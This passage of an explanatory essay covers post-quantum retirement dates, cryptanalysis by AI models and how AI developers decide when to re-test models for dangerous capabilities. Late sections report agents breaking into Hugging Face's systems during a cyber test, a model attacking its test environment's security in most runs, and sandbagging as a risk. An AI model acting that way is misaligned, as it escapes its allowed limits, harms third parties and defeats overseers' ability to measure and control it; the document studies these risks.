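Under NIST's draft, RSA-3072 would have been fully acceptable in December 2035 and forbidden in January 2036. Mike Gardiner replied to a request for comments (Moody, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2024) that this seemed odd, and asked why NIST didn't deprecate everything in 2030 or 2033. The final report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). The five years before the ban are meant for lower-risk systems and older technology (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography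 After 2035*, 2026).

In the discussion that Moody opened, NIST's Andrew Regenscheid explained that users have to assume a disallowed algorithm is breakable. Banning RSA after 2035 is not a forecast that someone will have broken it by then. Users may still combine a disallowed algorithm with an approved post-quantum one, as long as the combination stays secure even if the disallowed algorithm is broken.

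Another commenter, Mike Ounsworth, noticed that the draft gave NIST no way to bring the dates forward if quantum research went faster than expected. This could soon matter, because on 1 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory urging a faster migration. Readers took it to mean anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine" (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). Two days later NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security.

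### Why key establishment comes before signatures

President Trump had already set earlier dates for the most important federal systems. His Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies until 31 December 2030 to adopt post-quantum algorithms for key establishment and until 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. These deadlines apply to systems the government has designated as high-value assets and to those where a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact. National security systems follow a separate NSA schedule. Other civilian systems have until 2035 under guidance from the White House budget office, according to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*.

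Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. Someone who records the whole exchange today can keep it until a quantum computer is available, then recover the key and read everything the two computers sent. With this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", an attack in 2036 can expose a message from 2026, so every year of delay adds to the recordings that an attacker can later decrypt.

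A digital signature shows who sent something and that nobody has altered it. When a computer uses one to check a login, the signature only has to be secure at that moment. A quantum computer built in 2036 couldn't be used to forge a login in 2026. Moody and colleagues therefore wrote in their draft that login systems could keep using the old algorithms until a capable quantum computer exists. Operators would then have to disable those algorithms.

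Signatures also take longer to replace. The *US Federal PQC Mandate* guide explains that agencies must rebuild the chains of certificates that computers use to verify each other's identity, whereas new key establishment is a smaller change. Post-quantum signatures are larger, too. Regenscheid's slides, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), list 384 bytes for an RSA-3072 signature and 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements.

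Some signatures need to be replaced before 2031, however. Many devices check a signature before they install new software, and the manufacturer can't always update the part that does the checking. If a device that can't be updated this way might still be in use when quantum computers can forge today's signatures, it needs to require post-quantum signatures from the day it leaves the factory.

### Mosca's inequality

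Users can't tell from an algorithm's retirement date how long their data will be safe. The contributor who suggested "> 2060" had often met people who thought NIST approved 112-bit encryption for any data until 2030. The contributor understood the approval to cover only data that would no longer need protection after 2030. Someone who encrypts a file in 2029 and needs to keep it secret for ten years must use an algorithm that will stay secure until 2039.

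Mosca's theorem, which Moody and colleagues use in their draft, also includes the time needed to change algorithms. Let X be the years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to migrate, and Z the years until a quantum computer can break the old algorithm. In the worst case, the organisation keeps using the old algorithm until the migration is finished, and an attacker records everything.

A record sent t years from now must stay secret until year t + X. The attacker can read it from year Z, so the record is exposed if t + X > Z. The last record under the old algorithm goes out at the end of the migration, when t = Y. Some data is therefore exposed if

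X + Y > Z.

Every record sent after year Z − X is exposed, so the exposed part of the migration period lasts X + Y − Z years, up to a maximum of Y years.

Suppose a hospital starts a five-year migration at the beginning of 2027, and its patient notes must stay secret for ten years. It sends the last note protected by the old algorithm at the end of 2031, and that note must stay secret until the end of 2041. If the quantum computer arrives at the beginning of 2043, Z is 16 and X + Y is 15, so the hospital has a year to spare. If it arrives at the beginning of 2039, Z is 12 and the hospital is three years short, so the notes it sends from 2029 to 2031 are exposed.

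Microsoft and other companies have warned that a capable quantum computer could appear much sooner, within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). With Z = 5, the attacker can read any recorded note from 2022 onwards that still needs protection. Even if the hospital could migrate overnight, it would protect only new notes, because someone may already have recorded the ones it sent between 2022 and 2026.

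For a login, X is close to zero, so the inequality becomes Y > Z. The operator only has to finish migrating before the attack exists. This is the argument for giving signatures an extra year. It fails for the devices with fixed checking software, because their Y includes the time until the last old device goes out of use.

Z is the least certain of the three numbers, and the federal documents of June 2026 don't estimate it. According to the *US Federal PQC Mandate* guide, the documents base their deadlines on the complexity of migration, alignment with other rules and the risk of harvesting. That seems reasonable, since an organisation can shorten Y but can't change Z.

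But migration may take longer than the deadlines allow. NIST estimates that a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to go from a standard to full use. It published the main post-quantum standards in August 2024, so full use would come between 2034 and 2044, and the 2035 date is near the optimistic end. The executive order gives the most important systems a little over six years after the standards' publication to change how they establish keys. EconoTimes reports that a government audit in October 2026 found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined, and that the gaps included missing inventories of the systems that need to change.

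### What makes these schedules possible

A common unit of strength lets NIST retire many algorithms with one rule, without debating separate dates for RSA-2048 and an elliptic curve of equal strength. Ounsworth worried that what the rule excludes could keep changing, because a big advance in factoring would lower the strength of every RSA key. I think that is mostly an advantage. If RSA-2048 fell below 112 bits, a rule written in bits would exclude it without being rewritten, although someone would still have to update the estimate of its strength.

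The unit works less well for quantum attacks, since nobody can yet predict the cost, speed and memory of the machines. NIST sorts post-quantum algorithms into broad categories, defined by comparison with well-studied problems. Category 5, for example, corresponds to the difficulty of finding an AES-256 key. HIPAA experts lack even this kind of benchmark, because HHS names no standard attack to measure a dataset against.

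A schedule also needs someone with the authority to set it. NIST's dates bind federal agencies, and the executive order calls for a rule that would make government contractors comply with its standards by the end of 2030. That gives suppliers a reason to change their products for all customers. NIST (2025) removed the dates from a draft revision of its key-management guidance and referred readers to the document by Barker and Roginsky, so that agencies could find them in one place. Outside the government, NIST's schedule is mainly a planning aid, but others are working to similar dates. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, according to Coker, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029.

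Finally, users need a replacement before an algorithm is retired. In August 2024 NIST approved ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Three months later it published draft end dates for the old algorithms. Without approved replacements, a ban would have forced agencies to choose between breaking the rule and turning off their encryption. Replacements may fail too, so NIST recommends crypto agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another while systems keep running. A hospital whose scrubbed notes are no longer anonymous has no equivalent standard to switch to, and its expert may have to choose between removing much more of the text and not releasing the notes.

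## How retirement dates move when attacks improve faster than expected

Anyone who sets a retirement date for an algorithm has to guess how fast attacks on it will improve. Attackers can progress faster than that guess by weakening the algorithm gradually over many years, by breaking it outright, or by finding a way to carry out a known attack with fewer resources. Users get years of warning in some of these cases and none in others.

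### SHA-1 and slow erosion

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. A digital signature covers the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, which was roughly 2,000 times fewer but still too many at the time for anyone to demonstrate a collision.

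| Date | Event | Years after the 2005 attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010 | 1 |
| January 2011 | NIST lets agencies continue until the end of 2013 at their own risk | 6 |
| January 2014 | The ban on new signatures takes effect | 9 |
| February 2017 | Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produce the first public collision | 12 |
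| December 2022 | NIST sets an end date for all remaining uses | 18 |
| December 2030 | Last month in which federal agencies may use SHA-1 | 26 |

NIST did not bring SHA-1's retirement forward after the 2005 attack. It had already said in 2004 that it would phase SHA-1 out by 2010, because computers were getting faster, and it later gave agencies three more years. The ban still came three years before the collision, so the schedule worked for those who followed it, but many others didn't. The big web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only around the time of the collision, and a contributor to the online discussion *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns* recalled that Microsoft took almost ten years to finish removing SHA-1. The same contributor also warned that hasty changes to the certificate system can cause failures that are very expensive to repair.

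The 2017 SHA-1 collision took about 2^63 computations, so SHA-1 had lost 17 of its 80 bits of collision resistance. If an attacker's computing power doubles every two years, losing 17 bits moves the retirement date 34 years earlier. People could follow most of this decline as it happened, because cryptographers publish how many computations their best attacks need. A standards body can use that number as a trigger, for example by withdrawing approval for new signatures within five years of a published attack that needs fewer than 2^70 computations.

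### SIKE and the sudden break

A trigger of that kind would have been useless for SIKE, a post-quantum key establishment method whose core idea dated from 2011. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered its keys in about an hour on a single ordinary PC, according to SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour*.

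Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reports that, after the first attack, another expert soon cut the time needed to break the scheme to 10 minutes for the low-security version and a couple of hours for the high-security one. Longer keys therefore would not have kept the scheme secure. The attack used extra information that the two sides publish to agree on a key, and a 1997 theorem that nobody had thought to apply.

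On the day before the attack, the formula d × (s − a) would have given SIKE a lifetime of decades. A shorter expiry term wouldn't have helped, because experts were already examining SIKE constantly. Combining SIKE with another method did help. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an eavesdropper who had recorded the traffic would have needed to break both.

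### A cheaper quantum attack on elliptic curves

Shor's algorithm has been public since the 1990s, but it is still not known how large a quantum computer must be to break elliptic-curve cryptography with it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives Google's new estimates for 256-bit curves, which most cryptocurrencies use.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone, so engineers combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Google's researchers designed one version of the attack that uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations, and another that uses fewer than 1,450 and 70 million, respectively. They estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run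 either version in a few minutes.

The 20-fold reduction in the number of qubits needed brings the date of a break closer without any improvement in hardware. It equals log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings in the number of usable qubits. If the largest quantum computer doubled its usable qubits every 18 months, the attack would arrive about 6.5 years sooner. The hospital that had a year to spare under Mosca's inequality would now be 5.5 years short.

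Google withheld the attack circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets others check its estimate of the resources the attack needs without learning how the circuits work. Such a proof suits a trigger well, because a standards body can verify that the attack needs fewer resources than before without revealing the method to attackers.

Shortly before releasing these estimates, Google set a 2029 target for its own migration, six years ahead of NIST's final date for the old public-key algorithms. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cites progress in hardware, error correction and estimates for factoring. It also recommends prioritizing authentication, which relies on signatures, whereas the US executive order sets the earlier deadline for key establishment. Both priorities can be right, but signatures can wait only if the migration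 will finish before a quantum computer can break them, and Google evidently no longer wants to count on that.

### HAWK and the shortened AES

In July 2026, AI made the research needed to find attacks easier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affects any deployed system.

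HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker recovers the key by finding very short steps between points, which takes roughly 2^(0.292β) operations for a search in β dimensions. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could halve the number of security bits. Pulles is a member of the HAWK team, so the designers had in effect identified in advance the discovery that would defeat their scheme. Nobody knew of such a symmetry at the time, but Mythos later found one.

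In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis reduce the search for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 211 dimensions to 129. Since 0.292 × 211 is about 62 and 0.292 × 129 is about 38, the work for one search falls from about 2^62 to 2^38. Anthropic's announcement gives the expected work for the whole attack as 2^64 before and 2^38 after. Straznickas and Weis then recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, taking a few hours for each on one server.

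HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a practice target for others to attack. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimated number of basic operations needed for an attack fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108. Nobody can do 2^108 operations, but NIST's lowest category for post-quantum algorithms corresponds to about 2^143, so HAWK-512 went from just above that level to far below it.

The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing fees. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

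NIST moved HAWK into the third round of its signature competition on 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Straznickas and Weis quote NIST's report on the previous round, in which NIST asked for more study of HAWK's assumptions and judged that earlier attack techniques "currently appear inapplicable". That judgment stood publicly for about two months. Anthropic told the designers about an attack in June and published it on 28 July, and the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026). NIST's only visible response is a line on its competition page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, noting the withdrawal. Doubling the keys would have restored the security, but small size was HAWK's main selling point.

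SHA-1 stayed approved for new signatures for nine years after a theoretical attack on it in 2005. HAWK left the competition less than a day after an equally theoretical attack on its full-size versions, because nobody had to replace it in existing systems.

The AES result is more modest. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptanalysts test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, put the best earlier attacks at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Full AES-128 has ten rounds. Mythos made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, but the attacker would still need 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under one key. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) puts the gain at only 2.7 bits when the work of collecting those messages is included.

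The two results also differ in how far outsiders can trust them. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is too slow to run, so it exists only as an analysis on paper. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

### Warnings about systems in use

By December, the reassurance that no deployed system was affected applied only to the July results. The NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography people already rely on, though they said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). This strategy,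 known as "harvest now, decrypt later", therefore no longer depends only on quantum computers.

Several companies moved their dates at once. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, a security newsletter, lists the changes:

| Organisation | New date |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Stops trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, on 15 March 2027 |
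| Cloudflare | Full post-quantum migration in 2027, previously 2029 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Own systems migrated in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned |

Chrome's deadline comes a little over three months after the NSA's warning. With SHA-1, browsers took about 12 years to get that far.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They have not said which algorithms are affected, how much computation an attack would take, or whether it needs a quantum computer. Withholding the method is sensible, but it is very hard to choose a new retirement date without knowing how much computation an attack takes. A hospital that sends patient notes over the internet can't tell whether its encryption has lost 10 bits of security, which might leave it decades, or is as weak as SIKE proved to be in July 2022,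 so it can only follow the companies that know more. With its zero-knowledge proof in March, Google showed that a company can sometimes publish a checkable figure for the computation required without revealing the method.

### What years of expert review are worth

Cryptographers can seldom prove that an algorithm is secure. According to Quanta Magazine, they become confident in it once enough people have tried for long enough to break it and failed. If AI models can now find flaws that those people missed, a long record of withstanding attacks should count for less.

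As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 proposed schemes contain a flaw that a 2026 model could find, and that years of human review expose and eliminate half of these. Of the 85 schemes that remain, 15 are still flawed, or about 18%. Those flaws did little harm while attackers were no better at finding them than the reviewers, but an attacker with the new model can find all 15.

CryptanalysisBench offers a rough test. Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 tasks, mostly from past NIST competitions, in which a model has to write a program that breaks a real scheme. A computer runs the program against fresh keys, so the model can't pass with an attack that only sounds convincing. The five models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. They may have remembered some of these attacks from published papers, though the researchers read the models' working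 and often found different attacks or variants of the published ones.

The results for the other 142 schemes are more informative because the researchers found no published practical attacks on them. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of an encryption scheme called SpoC with just two queries, and one found an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. So at least some of the 142 had hidden flaws. But most had lost their competitions, many in the first round, and experts had little reason to keep studying them afterwards, so they had gone unbroken more because of neglect than because they had withstood review.

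HAWK is better evidence, since experts were studying it closely. But the Mythos attack was not the only one. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a weaker attack, in a draft dated 17 July, and the mathematicians Mureau and Pellet-Mary published another on 30 July in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*. For HAWK-512, the best proven method had needed searches in 513 dimensions. The GPT-5.6 and Mureau–Pellet-Mary attacks both needed 385, and the Mythos attack needed 257. Without Mythos, HAWK would probably still have been in trouble by August, so Mythos may have brought HAWK's end forward by only a few weeks or months.

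Two people broke SIKE after it had survived for 11 years, so time alone was never very strong evidence of security. AES has held up well so far. A capable model spent a week on it, the most studied cipher in the world, and improved an attack on a weakened version by a few bits. This may be because designers of ciphers like AES are free to mix the data in a deliberately messy way, while public-key schemes need tidy mathematics that lets the key's owner undo a calculation nobody else can. That mathematics may contain symmetries that everyone has overlooked. It therefore seems reasonable to discount a young public-key scheme's record of surviving attacks heavily, and that of AES only a little.

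Defenders can use the same models, however. Suppose an AI review finds 12 of the 15 flawed survivors in the example above. That leaves 73 schemes, of which 3, or about 4%, are flawed, a much lower share than after human review alone. Anthropic expects designers who work with AI to keep improving their standards in this way, and Fluri and colleagues offer their benchmark for testing candidates before deployment. The timing also helps, because governments are now replacing their public-key algorithms, and a flaw costs much less to fix now than after the replacement is in every device.

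Some evidence already supports this reply. In late November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the type of mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack on both standards, which would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

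An AI review that finds no weakness is still hard to interpret. Mythos's first runs on AES ended with messages that such a well-studied cipher had no easy weaknesses to find. The researcher told the model to look for new ideas and kept sending it back, and days later it found the improved attack. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the record would have shown that an advanced model had reviewed seven-round AES and found nothing. A report of such a review should state which model was used, how long it ran and how much the researcher urged it to continue. The release of a much stronger model is a good reason to repeat the review.

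Models can also produce plausible attacks faster than experts can check them. After the HAWK announcement, cryptographers on NIST's mailing list called for AI-assisted attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. A standards body that adopts this rule will get fewer false alarms from its triggers, but it may react late to a real attack that takes too much computation to demonstrate, as the first attack on SHA-1 did.

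AI review also helps only the schemes that somebody pays to review. A major result costs around $100,000, which a national standards body can afford for every candidate, but the maker of an industrial controller with its own private cipher may never try it. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard, shows how much such a review might find. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

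## What makes AI developers test a model for dangerous capabilities again

Cryptographers can measure an attack in operations, so a standards body can set the number at which an algorithm must be retired. AI developers have no comparable unit for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. They describe the dangerous level in words, test whether a model has reached it, and largely decide for themselves when a result is too old to rely on. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with published rules for doing this.

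### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take certain precautions. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A developer that relies on the model's limited abilities has to test again whenever the model might have become more capable, while one that relies on safeguards has to test again whenever attackers might have found a way around them.

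OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and controls against theft of the weights.

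A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that this wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results show that the model had crossed the threshold.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that are good enough for that level.

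OpenAI first had to act on this threshold in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

The proof took another 25 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient,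 and released it two days later, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

"We cannot rule it out" is a better trigger than "we have shown it" because it makes the developer act while the evidence is still unclear. But OpenAI had not finished the other half of its promise. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model came near Critical, but it was still promising a revision on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI had to work out the safeguards for this level while the model was already in training. The halt was only partial, since smaller-scale training continued under the new controls.

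Companies don't all set thresholds for the same dangers. Google DeepMind has one for cyberattacks, but the current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not. OpenAI would have to act if a model had Astra's skills, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold aimed at those skills.

### What each kind of trigger detects and misses

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so a rule based on training compute gives plenty of warning and is hard to dispute. But it misses progress from other sources. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it build better models with less extra training than before. Its framework also covers distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if they are unexpectedly capable.

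Testing at fixed intervals catches gradual progress but misses anything that happens between test dates. Deadlines can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the delay gave staff time to get better performance out of the model, so the company extended the interval to six months. Some tests still left out basic ways to improve the model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so a low score on them may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

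Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the decision to re-test a model mostly on jumps in measured ability. After a round of post-training (further training after a model's main training run), staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed, looking at its origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. If it is materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks, they do a full assessment.

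A re-test trigger based on general benchmark scores catches any gain that raises those scores, whatever its source, including a better algorithm. It could miss a narrow skill that the benchmarks don't measure, and it can't detect improvement on a test where the previous model already got full marks. It could also miss a gain in a model that deliberately scores low, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

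New tools and further training can make an old result irrelevant without a new model. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, releasing its weights or adding major features. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots, which are always-on agents that run on the model Astra, to the system card that reports Astra's safety tests. This trigger works for changes the developer makes, but users can also connect a model to tools the developer never tried. OpenAI therefore treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed", which sets no deadline.

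An incident can expose a failure that no test was designed to detect. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cyber test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also began monitoring training runs it had previously excluded.

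OpenAI also designed a new test based on the incident. Researchers gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. Incidents are most useful as triggers where small failures come before big ones. With biological weapons, the first incident could already be the disaster that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

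Another developer's release can show that a dangerous ability is now achievable. If a rival finds that ability in a model of similar size and training, a developer whose own tests found nothing has a good reason to test harder. But rivals don't release everything they have, so this trigger may come late. In the three frameworks, other companies' models mainly affect which safeguards a developer needs, and they affect when it should test again only indirectly.

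### From compute multiples to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required the company to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with half the computation counts as a doubling.

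The policy also included a buffer, so that a model that passed should still be below the dangerous level if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold. Since the next test was due at a fourfold increase, this left a 1.5-fold margin for error.

The compute rule triggers tests more often when progress is faster, unlike a fixed deadline. In an example from Anthropic, computation and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and a fourfold increase would take less than four months. At both rates, the three-month deadline would still come first.

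Google DeepMind followed with its first framework in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic soon found that it couldn't measure the buffer. In its review of the first year, the company acknowledged that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish a sixfold margin, because no available technique could confidently predict what a scaled-up model would do. Staff had relied on rough predictions instead. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure and kept the fourfold trigger. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The cryptographers' formula for an algorithm's lifetime, d × (s − a), has the same weakness, because no one can use it without knowing the distance s − a.

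By February 2026 it was getting harder to argue that a model was still below a capability threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the old system with regular Risk Reports on its models.

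The research threshold has changed twice since then. It depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because of these changes, a finding from March that a model was below the threshold can't simply be compared with one from August.

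The new version got a mixed reception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

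The critics have a point about re-testing. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was three days late in 2024 because the old rule set a fixed date. They would find it much harder to catch a company failing to notice that a model has become "significantly more capable". But the old rule also produced rushed tests and a buffer that nobody could measure, so keeping it unchanged would have given outsiders a deadline to check without making the results much more reliable.

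### The company rules in force

| Company | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks (analysis due within 30 days) | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published analysis of the risks and whether the benefits justify them |
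| OpenAI | New frontier model, much more capable agent, major change in how people can use a model, or unexpectedly large gain from an update | None for re-testing a model | Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | First outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain that could undermine the earlier finding | None for re-testing a model; review of the framework at least once a year | "Appropriate governance function" | Safeguards and a written safety case before outside release |

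Most of these triggers depend on the developer releasing or changing something. They work less well for a model that has been on sale for a year while its users get better at using it. Anthropic comes closest to covering this case, since each of its Risk Reports includes every model it offers to the public. But its safety judgments don't expire when the next report is due, as a three-year certificate for hospital data does after three years. If a report came out late, Anthropic would have broken its policy, but nobody would have to stop using the model.

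Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous capability level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach the dangerous level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level. If they find it is still far away, they may move the threshold instead of adding safeguards. This makes sense if the test was too sensitive, but it also lets people under pressure to release a model change the threshold that is delaying them, so the company should publish its reason for each change.

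One of Google DeepMind's thresholds can't be tested in advance. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. A model could reach this threshold months after release without changing, because researchers learned to use it better. The company therefore looks at its own research as well as at test scores. It argues that this is enough because nobody else is likely to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI has begun to automate some parts of the work.

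At all three companies, the people who decide whether to re-test a model work for the company that wants to sell it. A reviewer in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the framework's governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must get an outside opinion on a Risk Report's substance if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request such an opinion.

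### What the law adds

Three sets of legal rules now overlap with these promises. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What prompts a new assessment or report | Fixed interval | Who decides | What follows |
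|---|---|---|---|---|
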